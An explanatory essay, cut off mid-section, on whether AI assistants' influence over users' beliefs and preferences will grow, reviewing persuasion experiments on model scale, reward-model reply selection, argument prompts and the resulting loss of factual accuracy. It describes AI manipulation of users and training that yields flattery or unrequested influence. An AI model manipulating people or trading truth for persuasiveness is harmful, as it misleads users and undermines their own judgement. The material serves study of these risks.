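# How AI influence on users could grow with persuasive skill and knowledge of the user

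## What it would mean for AI influence to grow

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs that run on large language models, software that learns from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. People use them for work, study and advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of users regularly ask for such advice. Assistants can change what these people think and do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI has already out-persuaded expert humans in text dialogue, and some forecasters expect superhuman persuasion, clearly above the ability of the best human persuaders. Whether assistants will come to shape what their users want, and will do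 so more as they improve, depends on several separate claims, which are worth distinguishing before looking at any evidence.

### What a conversation can change

Suppose a hospital nurse asks an assistant whether she should retrain as a software developer. The conversation might change one of her beliefs, such as how likely a newcomer is to find a developer's job. It might change her attitude, meaning how favourably she views retraining, which a researcher could ask her to rate from 0 to 100. It might change a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective comparison of one thing with another. For example, she might rank looking after patients above regular hours before the conversation and below them afterwards. The conversation might also change her behaviour, for example if she hands in her notice.

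How much an AI changes people's attitudes can be a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which models talked to UK adults about real petitions, and it measured both what people thought of the petition and whether they signed it. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen experimental conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was reliably different from zero. With so few conditions, the studies could have missed a modest link. Even so, a change in the nurse's rating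 should not be treated as a forecast that she will resign.

Preferences need more care, because some of them are only beliefs at one remove. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the case of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns which one will win. She now prefers that ticket, but all she ever wanted was to win. They call such a preference derived, and contrast it with fundamental preferences, which do not rest on any others. Their own numerical example, about applying to a university, is close to the nurse's problem. Suppose that making the effort and getting a place is worth 20 to her, making the effort and failing is worth −10, not applying is worth 0, and she puts her chance of a place at 0.4. The expected utility of applying is then

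0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

which is more than 0, so she applies.

An assistant could talk her out of applying in two ways. It could convince her that her chance is only 0.3, which lowers the expected utility to −1. Or, without changing her estimate of her chance, it could lead her to care less about the new career, so that a place is worth 10 to her instead of 20, which lowers the expected utility to −2. Either way she stays at the hospital, and she might give the same answer on a questionnaire about applying. Only the change from 20 to 10 is preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants or values rather than what she believes about how to get it.

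Some economists have doubted that the distinction matters. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changing information and prices, could explain habits, fashions and even the effects of advertising. If they were right, the fear that AI will change what people want would reduce to a fear that it will change what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to resist this view. The plainest is that children outgrow their favourite activities, and it would be strange to say that they have merely learned new facts about them.

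AI influence can also distort what a person does while leaving her beliefs and values unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her about what grows there, or press her into ranking economic need above the forest. She might also see the facts correctly and care about the forest as much as ever, but submit a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that does not express her position. For the nurse, the equivalent is sending a resignation letter drafted by the assistant that she would not have written herself.

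### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving reasons they can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to convince Tonya with reasons and will not use force. He might instead exaggerate the advantages of the course he favours, or make her feel guilty for preferring another. An assistant talking to a woman deciding whether to stay in nursing could show her the vacancy figures and starting salaries and leave the judgement to her, or it could play on her guilt by telling her that staying would be letting her children down.

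Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or something separate from it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can examine and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. It defines manipulative output as output that is likely to change or reinforce people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the way they make the decision. The broader usage suits the experimental literature better, because a shift in someone's rating does not show how the shift came about.

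They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. An AI assistant poses a more awkward case when it states only true facts but leaves out those that point the other way. The user can check every reason it gives and still be misled overall. Neither label settles whether the influence did her any good: sound reasons can lead someone who lacks a crucial fact into harm, and the nurse might be happier in the job that an assistant manipulated her into taking.

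### Ability and exerted influence

A model's ability to influence people is the change it could bring about if someone used it for that purpose and they paid attention. Its exerted influence is the change it actually brings about. If an assistant could move opinion on a question by ten points, but the question comes up with only one user in a hundred, the average opinion among its users moves by a tenth of a point. Simon regards persuasiveness as the easy part and attention as the scarce resource. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) similarly doubts that winning short experimental conversations shows equal power in the world. Linch's definition of persuasion extends well beyond argument to include relationship-building and the shaping of preferences.

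Influence can also be strong without exceptional persuasive skill. Friends and partners probably influence people more than strangers do because they spend more time with them. Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that if people spend much of their time with AIs, the effect on their opinions could be very large even without superhuman persuasion.

How often a model tries to influence users is distinct from both its ability to do so and its effect on them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure this frequency as propensity, by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies, and use efficacy for the resulting change in people. They found that a high count did not consistently predict success. Ordinary chat records seldom show what the user went on to do, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated conversations for their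 potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and treated actual distortion as a separate matter.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

In the first of two broad training stages, a language model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to get better at predicting what comes next. Researchers often measure a model's size by effective compute, the amount of calculation in this stage. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion fragments takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, and one with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about five thousand times as many. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025)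 includes both models in its experiments.

Post-training is everything after that, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant and sets how it behaves. In the common method that Sharma and colleagues outline, developers collect people's judgements of replies and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers can build a reward model around any measure they choose. If the measure is users' immediate approval, training may encourage flattery. The measure can also be persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, and used it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come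 from post-training, although more computing power in the first stage still helps. Persuasive skill could therefore grow even if models stopped getting bigger.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the relevant experiments share one design, and the *Levers* study is a typical case. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A treatment group then has a conversation of two to ten turns with a model whose instructions are to argue for a set position, and a control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect, in points, is

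average rating afterwards in the treatment group − average rating afterwards in the control group.

If both groups start at 40, and the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is 10 points. The other two points of the treatment group's rise would have happened anyway, perhaps because people reconsider a question after being asked it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so comparing the later ratings is enough to estimate the effect. The earlier ratings mainly make the estimate more precise.

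A trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues shows why a control group is needed to measure AI influence. Participants talked with GPT-4o for twenty minutes about health, careers or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% reported that they had followed its advice. The control group chatted about their hobbies with a model that had no instruction to advise them, and 59.5% of them also reported following its advice, a difference of about 16 percentage points.

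Controls also differ between studies, so effects of the same size may mean different things. In the contest between AI and expert humans, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure how much a conversation adds to or subtracts from the effect of one-sided reading.

An average change of ten points could mean that everybody shifted a little, or that a few people changed their minds completely while the rest didn't change. The average is also nearly always of attitudes, and the nurse's rating of "I should retrain" would rise by the same amount whether she had changed her estimate of the odds or her values.

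### The growth argument

The case for growing influence can now be set out in five premises.

1. Persuasive skill rises with model size and training.
2. Assistants learn more about each user, and this strengthens their influence.
3. Users' ability to notice, check and resist influence does not keep pace.
4. The effects found in experiments carry over to ordinary use, last, and reach preferences.
5. Assistants will exercise the ability, by design or because of pressures in their training.

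Therefore, capable assistants will shape their users' preferences more than present ones do.

Rising persuasive skill and better knowledge of the user might each increase AI influence without the other, so the argument may not need both premises. It is harder to drop the premise that the effects carry over to ordinary use, because the conclusion is about preferences outside the laboratory. The conclusion is also comparative, so even a tiny increase would make it true, and the interesting dispute is over the size of the increase. The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails, most obviously if people spend more hours with assistants that are no more persuasive than today's.

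Premise 1 would fail if persuasion had a ceiling and models were already close to it. Perhaps a clear, relevant and well-informed reply is nearly as persuasive as anything that could be said in ten minutes, and extra intelligence adds nothing a listener can use. Finding that larger models persuade no better than smaller ones would not be enough to show this, because post-training might still make a model of any given size more persuasive.

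Premise 2 could fail in two ways. Assistants might not learn much more than they know now, if users withhold information, switch off memory features or are hard to read. Or they might learn a great deal but gain little influence from it. Tailoring a message helps only if susceptibility, how much a given person is moved by a given kind of message, differs between people in ways that an assistant can detect. Knowing the nurse's life story helps little if the argument that works best on her also works best on nearly everyone else.

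Premise 3 is false only if users' resistance grows at least as fast as AI influence. Users might become more resistant by learning to recognise the tactics, taking warnings seriously, or having a second AI check what the first one told them. The premise can still be true if users improve in these ways, as long as influence grows faster.

Premise 4 combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own. People who pay close attention to arguments when a researcher pays them might skim or ignore the same arguments at home. The effect might fade within days. Or it might last without changing what people care about, so that the nurse rates retraining more highly for months but cares about her patients as much as before.

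Premise 5 could hold even if nobody instructs an assistant to persuade, because training that rewards approval or continued use could produce influence that no one asked for. The premise fails only if developers have little reason to steer users and their training methods do not accidentally produce assistants that steer them. In that case, an assistant that could talk the nurse into either career would instead help her work out which one she wants.

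## How persuasive effect changes with model size

The first premise of the growth argument is that persuasive skill depends on a model's size and training. Size is easier to forecast because the computing power behind leading models has grown at a fairly steady rate for years. If we know how much persuasiveness increases with size, we can roughly predict it from forecasts of computing power.

### What a logarithmic scaling law claims

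A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance on some task to its size. It is logarithmic if multiplying the size by a given factor always adds the same amount of performance. For persuasion it would read

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(size),

where b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. With b = 2, a model ten times larger is 2 points more persuasive, and a model a hundred times larger is 4 points more persuasive.

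The same law can sound alarming or reassuring, depending on how it is graphed. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, persuasive effect rises in a straight line with no sign of slowing, which can be described as "steady gains from scale". Plotted against size itself, it shoots up and then looks almost flat, because the second 2 points took ten times as much computing as the first. That can be described as "sharply diminishing returns". A bend in the straight line would be evidence against the law. To look for one, researchers check whether a more flexible curve fits the data better than a straight line does when both are plotted against the logarithm of size.

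### Single written messages

The first large test used single written messages rather than conversations. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models each write three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults and asked them how much they agreed with a position. Most participants read one message first, while a control group read nothing.

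Twenty-two of the models were open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and they ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave all 22 the same further training on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in persuasion would come from the models themselves and not from each company's own final training. The other two were leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

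A model of average size in this sample moved readers by 5.8 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count was associated with another 1.26 points, or about 2.9 points for ten times the parameters and 0.9 for a doubling. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the commercial models had 300 billion parameters each, and the fitted line predicts a 4.7-point gap between models of those two sizes. The lack of a significant difference looks like a plateau among the largest models, although more flexible curves fitted the data no better than the straight line.

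Message length, readability, moral language and emotional language did not predict persuasion, so they do not explain why larger models did better. A crude task-completion score, with one point each for legible writing, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side, did predict it. Models averaging 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero once the analysis accounted for this score. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored 3. If this explanation is right, persuasiveness increases with model size only until models can write a competent argument.

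Coherence is a plausible explanation, since the smallest model often produced incoherent text, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the slope itself. Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance and could not randomly assign coherence to models, so some other property of larger models could be responsible. They advise treating the explanation with caution. They also doubted that the plateau would extend to dialogue, where a larger model might have skills that it cannot use in a 200-word message.

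### The *Levers* experiments

*Levers*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. In these experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions on how to argue, so no model's result depends on a single style of argument.

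To isolate size, they compared 17 of the models without any extra training in persuasion. Ten were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and the researchers post-trained all ten on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other seven came with whatever post-training their developers had given them. From the smallest to the largest, effective compute rose about 64,000-fold. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

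| Model | Effective compute (10²¹ operations) | Post-training | Experiment | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 | shared | first | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | shared | first | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | shared | first | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | shared | first | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1,296 | developer's own | first | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36,450 | shared | first | 8.7 |
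| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 38,100 | developer's own | first | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 210,000 | developer's own | third | 10.5 |
| Grok-3-beta | about 464,000 | developer's own | third | 9.1 |

Across all 17 models, a tenfold increase in effective compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among the ten open models with shared post-training, where the comparison is cleanest, and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among commercial models post-trained by their developers. The interval for the commercial models is too wide to rule out an effect of size, but size does seem to have helped them less. A joint analysis of both groups put their slope 1.39 points below that of the open models (0.11 to 2.72).

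Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the trend was curved, by leaving out one result at a time and checking how well a straight line and a flexible curve predicted it. Across all the models, the two did about equally well. Among the ten with shared post-training, the curve did somewhat better, by a little under two standard errors, but the researchers kept the line. The individual results also suggest a curve. The effect rises by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest Qwen to the 7-billion-parameter one, but by only 1.4 from there to the largest Llama. A slope of 1.83 averages in the steeper rise among small models, a range that commercial developers moved beyond years ago, so 1.4 is probably the better guide to what the next tenfold increase would bring.

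### Why conversation may scale differently

Conversations with a model persuaded people more than messages it wrote. In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved participants by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved them 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o figures give an advantage of about 48%.

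There are good reasons to think that increasing a model's size would make it more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A message needs only one decent argument, and the reader can't interrupt. In a conversation, people raise objections that the model has to understand and answer, often with facts it could not have prepared, and it must do this several times without contradicting itself. A model can therefore be good enough at writing persuasive messages and still have a lot of room to improve in conversation.

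The two slopes do not show whether persuasive effect grows faster with model size in conversation than in written messages, because the studies measured size differently. The 2024 study used parameters and the later one used compute, which depends on both the parameters and the amount of training text. If the amount of text stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the slope for written messages is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and the slope halves to about 1.45. The slopes for conversation, 1.59 and 1.83, fall between those values. The advantage of conversation was 0.7 points larger for GPT-4.5 than for the smaller GPT-4o, but this is weak evidence because the figures come from two separate experiments and the difference is well within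 the margin of error.

The model sizes at which the gains occur are a better clue. Qwen1.5-7B took part in both studies. Its written messages were not detectably less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo's, but in conversation it scored 5.4 points to GPT-4o's 8.4. Post-training might explain some of that difference, but not the gap between the two Llama models, which had the same post-training and about the same amount of training text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 5.2 in the first experiment and 5.9 in the second, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 8.7 and 8.1. If a model of 8 billion parameters can stay on topic and write proper sentences, as it presumably can, then the larger Llama's advantage came from something else, and persuasion in conversation still improves with size beyond the point where written messages level off.

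### Ten and a hundred times the compute

Hackenburg and colleagues extended the line for all 17 models beyond the largest of them, starting from 10.6 points as the persuasive effect of a leading model in 2025:

- with 10 times the compute, 10.6 + 1.59 = 12.2 points
- with 100 times the compute, 10.6 + 3.19 = 13.8 points

(Twice 1.59 is 3.18, and the difference is due to rounding.) Across the interval for the slope, the hundredfold increase would add between 2.1 and 4.3 points.

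To turn this into years requires a rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks computing in the industry, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so a year brings 0.70 of a tenfold step:

- time for a tenfold increase: 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4 years
- time for a hundredfold increase: 2 ÷ 0.70 = 2.9 years
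- gain in persuasive effect: 0.70 × 1.59 = 1.1 points a year

Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold, so the tenfold increase would take 1.3 to 1.7 years. Counting from the end of the experiments in May 2025, leading models should have gained the first 1.6 points by about October 2026 and would gain the next 1.6 by early 2028.

Growth in training compute might slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and will reach the longest worthwhile duration, around nine months, in about 2027. Without that contribution, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), and a tenfold increase would take 1.8 years. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

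The line can't rise forever at any rate, because the rating scale stops at 100. Suppose the control group's average rating is 42. Even if every participant in the treatment group ended at 100, the effect would be 58 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, going from 10.6 to 58 would take about 30 tenfold increases, or 43 years of fivefold annual growth. The line will probably flatten much earlier than that, because people who already agree strongly have little room to move, and there may be limits to how far argument can shift anyone in a few minutes. The end of the scale is therefore no help in predicting when the line will flatten.

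The linear trend must also break down for small models. For a small enough model it predicts a negative effect, but realistically people would read nonsense and keep their opinions. The full curve is therefore likely S-shaped, flat for models that can't hold a conversation, steep while they learn to, and flat again once the listener is the main constraint. The middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line, so these experiments can't show how much further the steep part extends.

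### How far to trust the slope

Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest models in the sample. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, because industry insiders have said that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute. The figures for GPT-4o and Grok-3 are also outside estimates. If one of these figures is wrong by a factor of three, the model is misplaced by almost half a tenfold step in compute, which corresponds to about 0.8 points on the fitted line. Errors of that size can easily hide a slope among seven models. They do not affect the estimate of 1.83, which comes from the ten open models, because the compute used for those models is public.

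Differences in post-training are a bigger problem. Qwen1.5-72B-chat, which had its developer's post-training, scored 2.4 points higher than Qwen1.5-72B, a model of the same size that the researchers post-trained themselves. That is more than a tenfold increase in compute would add. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase. If companies post-train their largest models differently from their smaller ones, a comparison between commercial models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training. The shared post-training solves this for the open models, but it measures only what size adds to a fairly basic assistant, and nobody knows whether size adds the same amount to a highly polished one.

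The models are also old. Effective compute leaves out post-training and the extra computation that newer "reasoning" models do before they answer. Epoch AI combines many capability tests into one index, and estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. If persuasion benefits from the same improvements, it could grow faster than 1.1 points a year, even if the slope is correct.

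Newer experiments have not replaced the earlier estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives about 1.8 points per tenfold increase, citing one study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 Americans. They concluded that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, largely because the new models beat campaign advertisements, which an older Claude model had only matched. They did not estimate a slope for size, and their ranking would fit one poorly because Grok 4, with the largest training run that Epoch AI had recorded, was the least persuasive model overall. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, it raised the share of people in favour by 18.8 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22.4.

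In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 13.9 points for the AI models in the first two of their four studies, which began in October 2025. That is 3.3 points above the 2025 baseline, close to the increase the line gives for a hundred times more compute. The match is probably a coincidence, because the contest differed from the earlier experiments in other ways. All the models in the contest were told to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight styles in the earlier experiments. The conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and champion debaters had picked the topics as the easiest to argue.

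## How post-training and prompting change persuasive effect

A model's persuasiveness also depends on its post-training and its prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation begins. In the *Levers* experiments, changing either one could increase persuasiveness by the amount expected from about two years of growth in computing power.

### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. One was fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples so that it learns to imitate them. The examples were successful conversations from the first experiment. To find them, the researchers excluded the weakest models' conversations, then predicted each participant's final opinion from the issue, their initial opinion and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of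 conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, and trained on 9,270 of them.

Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain, possibly because the size of one person's shift is a poor measure of the quality of the arguments. Some participants would have shifted a lot in response to almost anything, so a model would gain little by imitating their conversations. The experiment did not test this explanation.

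The other method was the reward model described earlier, which chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn in this experiment and 20 in the third. It could learn from failed conversations as well as successful ones. To build it, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known results. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so the model had to predict the final shift in opinion from an unfinished exchange.

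Using a reward model worked much better. It added 2.32 points on average across the two Llama models, raising the one with 8 billion parameters from 5.9 points to 9.0 and the one with 405 billion from 7.6 to 9.8. The small Llama with a reward model therefore beat the large one without it, which had used about 50 times as much compute, and did at least as well as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

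Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the system they tested was not really small. It used GPT-4o to judge every reply and needed tens of thousands of conversations, with opinion ratings before and after each one. A small reward model might have done worse.

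On commercial models the gain was only 0.63 points, from an average of 9.8. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the persuasiveness of candidate replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly. Then

- the best of 12 replies beats the average reply by 1.63 × s
- the best of 20 replies beats the average reply by 1.87 × s

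Going from 12 candidates to 20 increases the gain by about 15%, but halving s halves the gain. The researchers suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model would have smaller differences between them to select on.

The study's method probably understates how persuasive a reward model could make an assistant. Each conversation kept to one style of argument, so the reward model could not choose between, for example, a story and a statistic. The study also used the reward model only to pick replies, whereas developers commonly use reward models to retrain the assistant.

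### Two releases of GPT-4o

The largest gain from post-training came from OpenAI's own work. Averaged over all conditions in the third experiment, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release (95% interval 2.91 to 4.09). Without a reward model, the persuasive effect was 11.8 points for the March release and 8.6 for the August release. The releases were less than eight months apart, whereas growth in computing power would take roughly three years to add 3.5 points at the recent rate.

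The comparison assumes that the releases are the same size and differ only in post-training, which outsiders believe but cannot check. It also doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive. Even without instructions to focus on information, the newer release made 9.4 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the older one.

### Eight sets of instructions

The eight styles of argument in these experiments came from eight prompts. Seven described a strategy, mostly drawn from research on political persuasion, and the basic prompt was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares their persuasive effects across all the experiments and gives the number of claims in the third experiment.

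| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Difference from basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
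| Basic | be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | connect the position to the user's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.34. The information prompt instructed the model to lead with its strongest evidence, prefer facts the user was unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.

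Some theories of political reasoning hold that people mainly defend the views of their own side, so facts should achieve little and appeals to identity or values should work better. The result instead fits a rival theory, that people of all political views move somewhat towards new information when they get it. But it doesn't show that facts beat listening or storytelling in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people think of AI as less empathic. Deep canvassing also spends its early turns on questions, and these conversations averaged only seven turns.

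### How much the number of claims explains

To test whether facts mattered beyond this one prompt, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Information density, the number of such claims in a conversation, strongly predicted persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect (0.23 to 0.38). Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages refer to variation between conditions, which is much smaller than the variation between individual people. Participants also agreed more strongly that they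 had learned a lot after conversations that used the more persuasive prompts, and this measure doesn't depend on counting claims.

It would be a mistake to read the 0.30 as what a model gains by adding one more fact. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the facts, and a prompt changes the tone and structure of a conversation too. Applied to particular cases, the figure misses in both directions:

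- The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, but the gain was 2.32.
- In the third experiment, the information prompt added 17.5 claims compared with the basic prompt. That predicts a gain of 5.2 points, but the gain was 2.8.

The content of the claims must also matter. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less, perhaps because learning that others agree with a policy is a weak reason to support it. The reward model seems to have improved replies without making them much denser.

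### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. If a score above 50 counts as accurate, 81% of all the claims were accurate. The third experiment shows how that share changed when models received the information prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
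|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | other seven | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | other seven | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | other seven | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | other seven | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
| Grok-3 | information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

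The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The reward model had the same effect on the Llama models, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations increased accuracy by 4.9 points but produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, however. Among the open models with shared post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The smallest Qwen model's claims were accurate 40% of the time, compared with 74% for the largest Llama model.

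The link between persuasion and falsehood has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, because a model that invents its evidence can invent exactly what it needs. Or they might be a by-product of making many claims, if a model that has to find 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of ones it knows well. To distinguish between these explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

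This favours the by-product explanation only slightly, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed what the model did. With around nine claims in a conversation, an extra 2.5% is about one more false claim in every four conversations. Comparing all the experimental conditions gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in the third experiment they were significantly less so. Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, yet it persuaded people less than GPT-4.5 did.

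If the by-product explanation is right, a developer could in principle remove the false claims and keep most of the persuasive effect. Until someone does, a user who talks to a highly persuasive model will probably hear more false claims, even if nobody told the model to deceive.

### Every lever at once

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt and post-training with personalisation. They trained a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of each combination, used it to select the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects, and then examined what happened in them. To avoid overstating the result, they made the prediction for each conversation without using data from that conversation.

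The persuasive effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the model's position, it was about 26 points, compared with 15. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% (roughly seven) were inaccurate. The averages across all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0% (roughly one). A July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 30.0% figure as 29.7%.

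Most of the 15.9 points came from the choice of model and the information prompt. GPT-4.5 with that prompt averaged 15.5 across all the other settings, so the reward model and personalisation can have added little. A campaign with access to a good commercial model could have come close to the maximum by writing one paragraph of instructions.

### Seven newer models

The 2026 comparison of seven frontier models by Chen and colleagues complicates this picture. The study had two experiments, with 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 that November. The experiments covered two American issues, raising the federal minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The outcome was the share of participants who took the model's side, so the results are in percentage points and can't be compared with points on the 0 to 100 scale.

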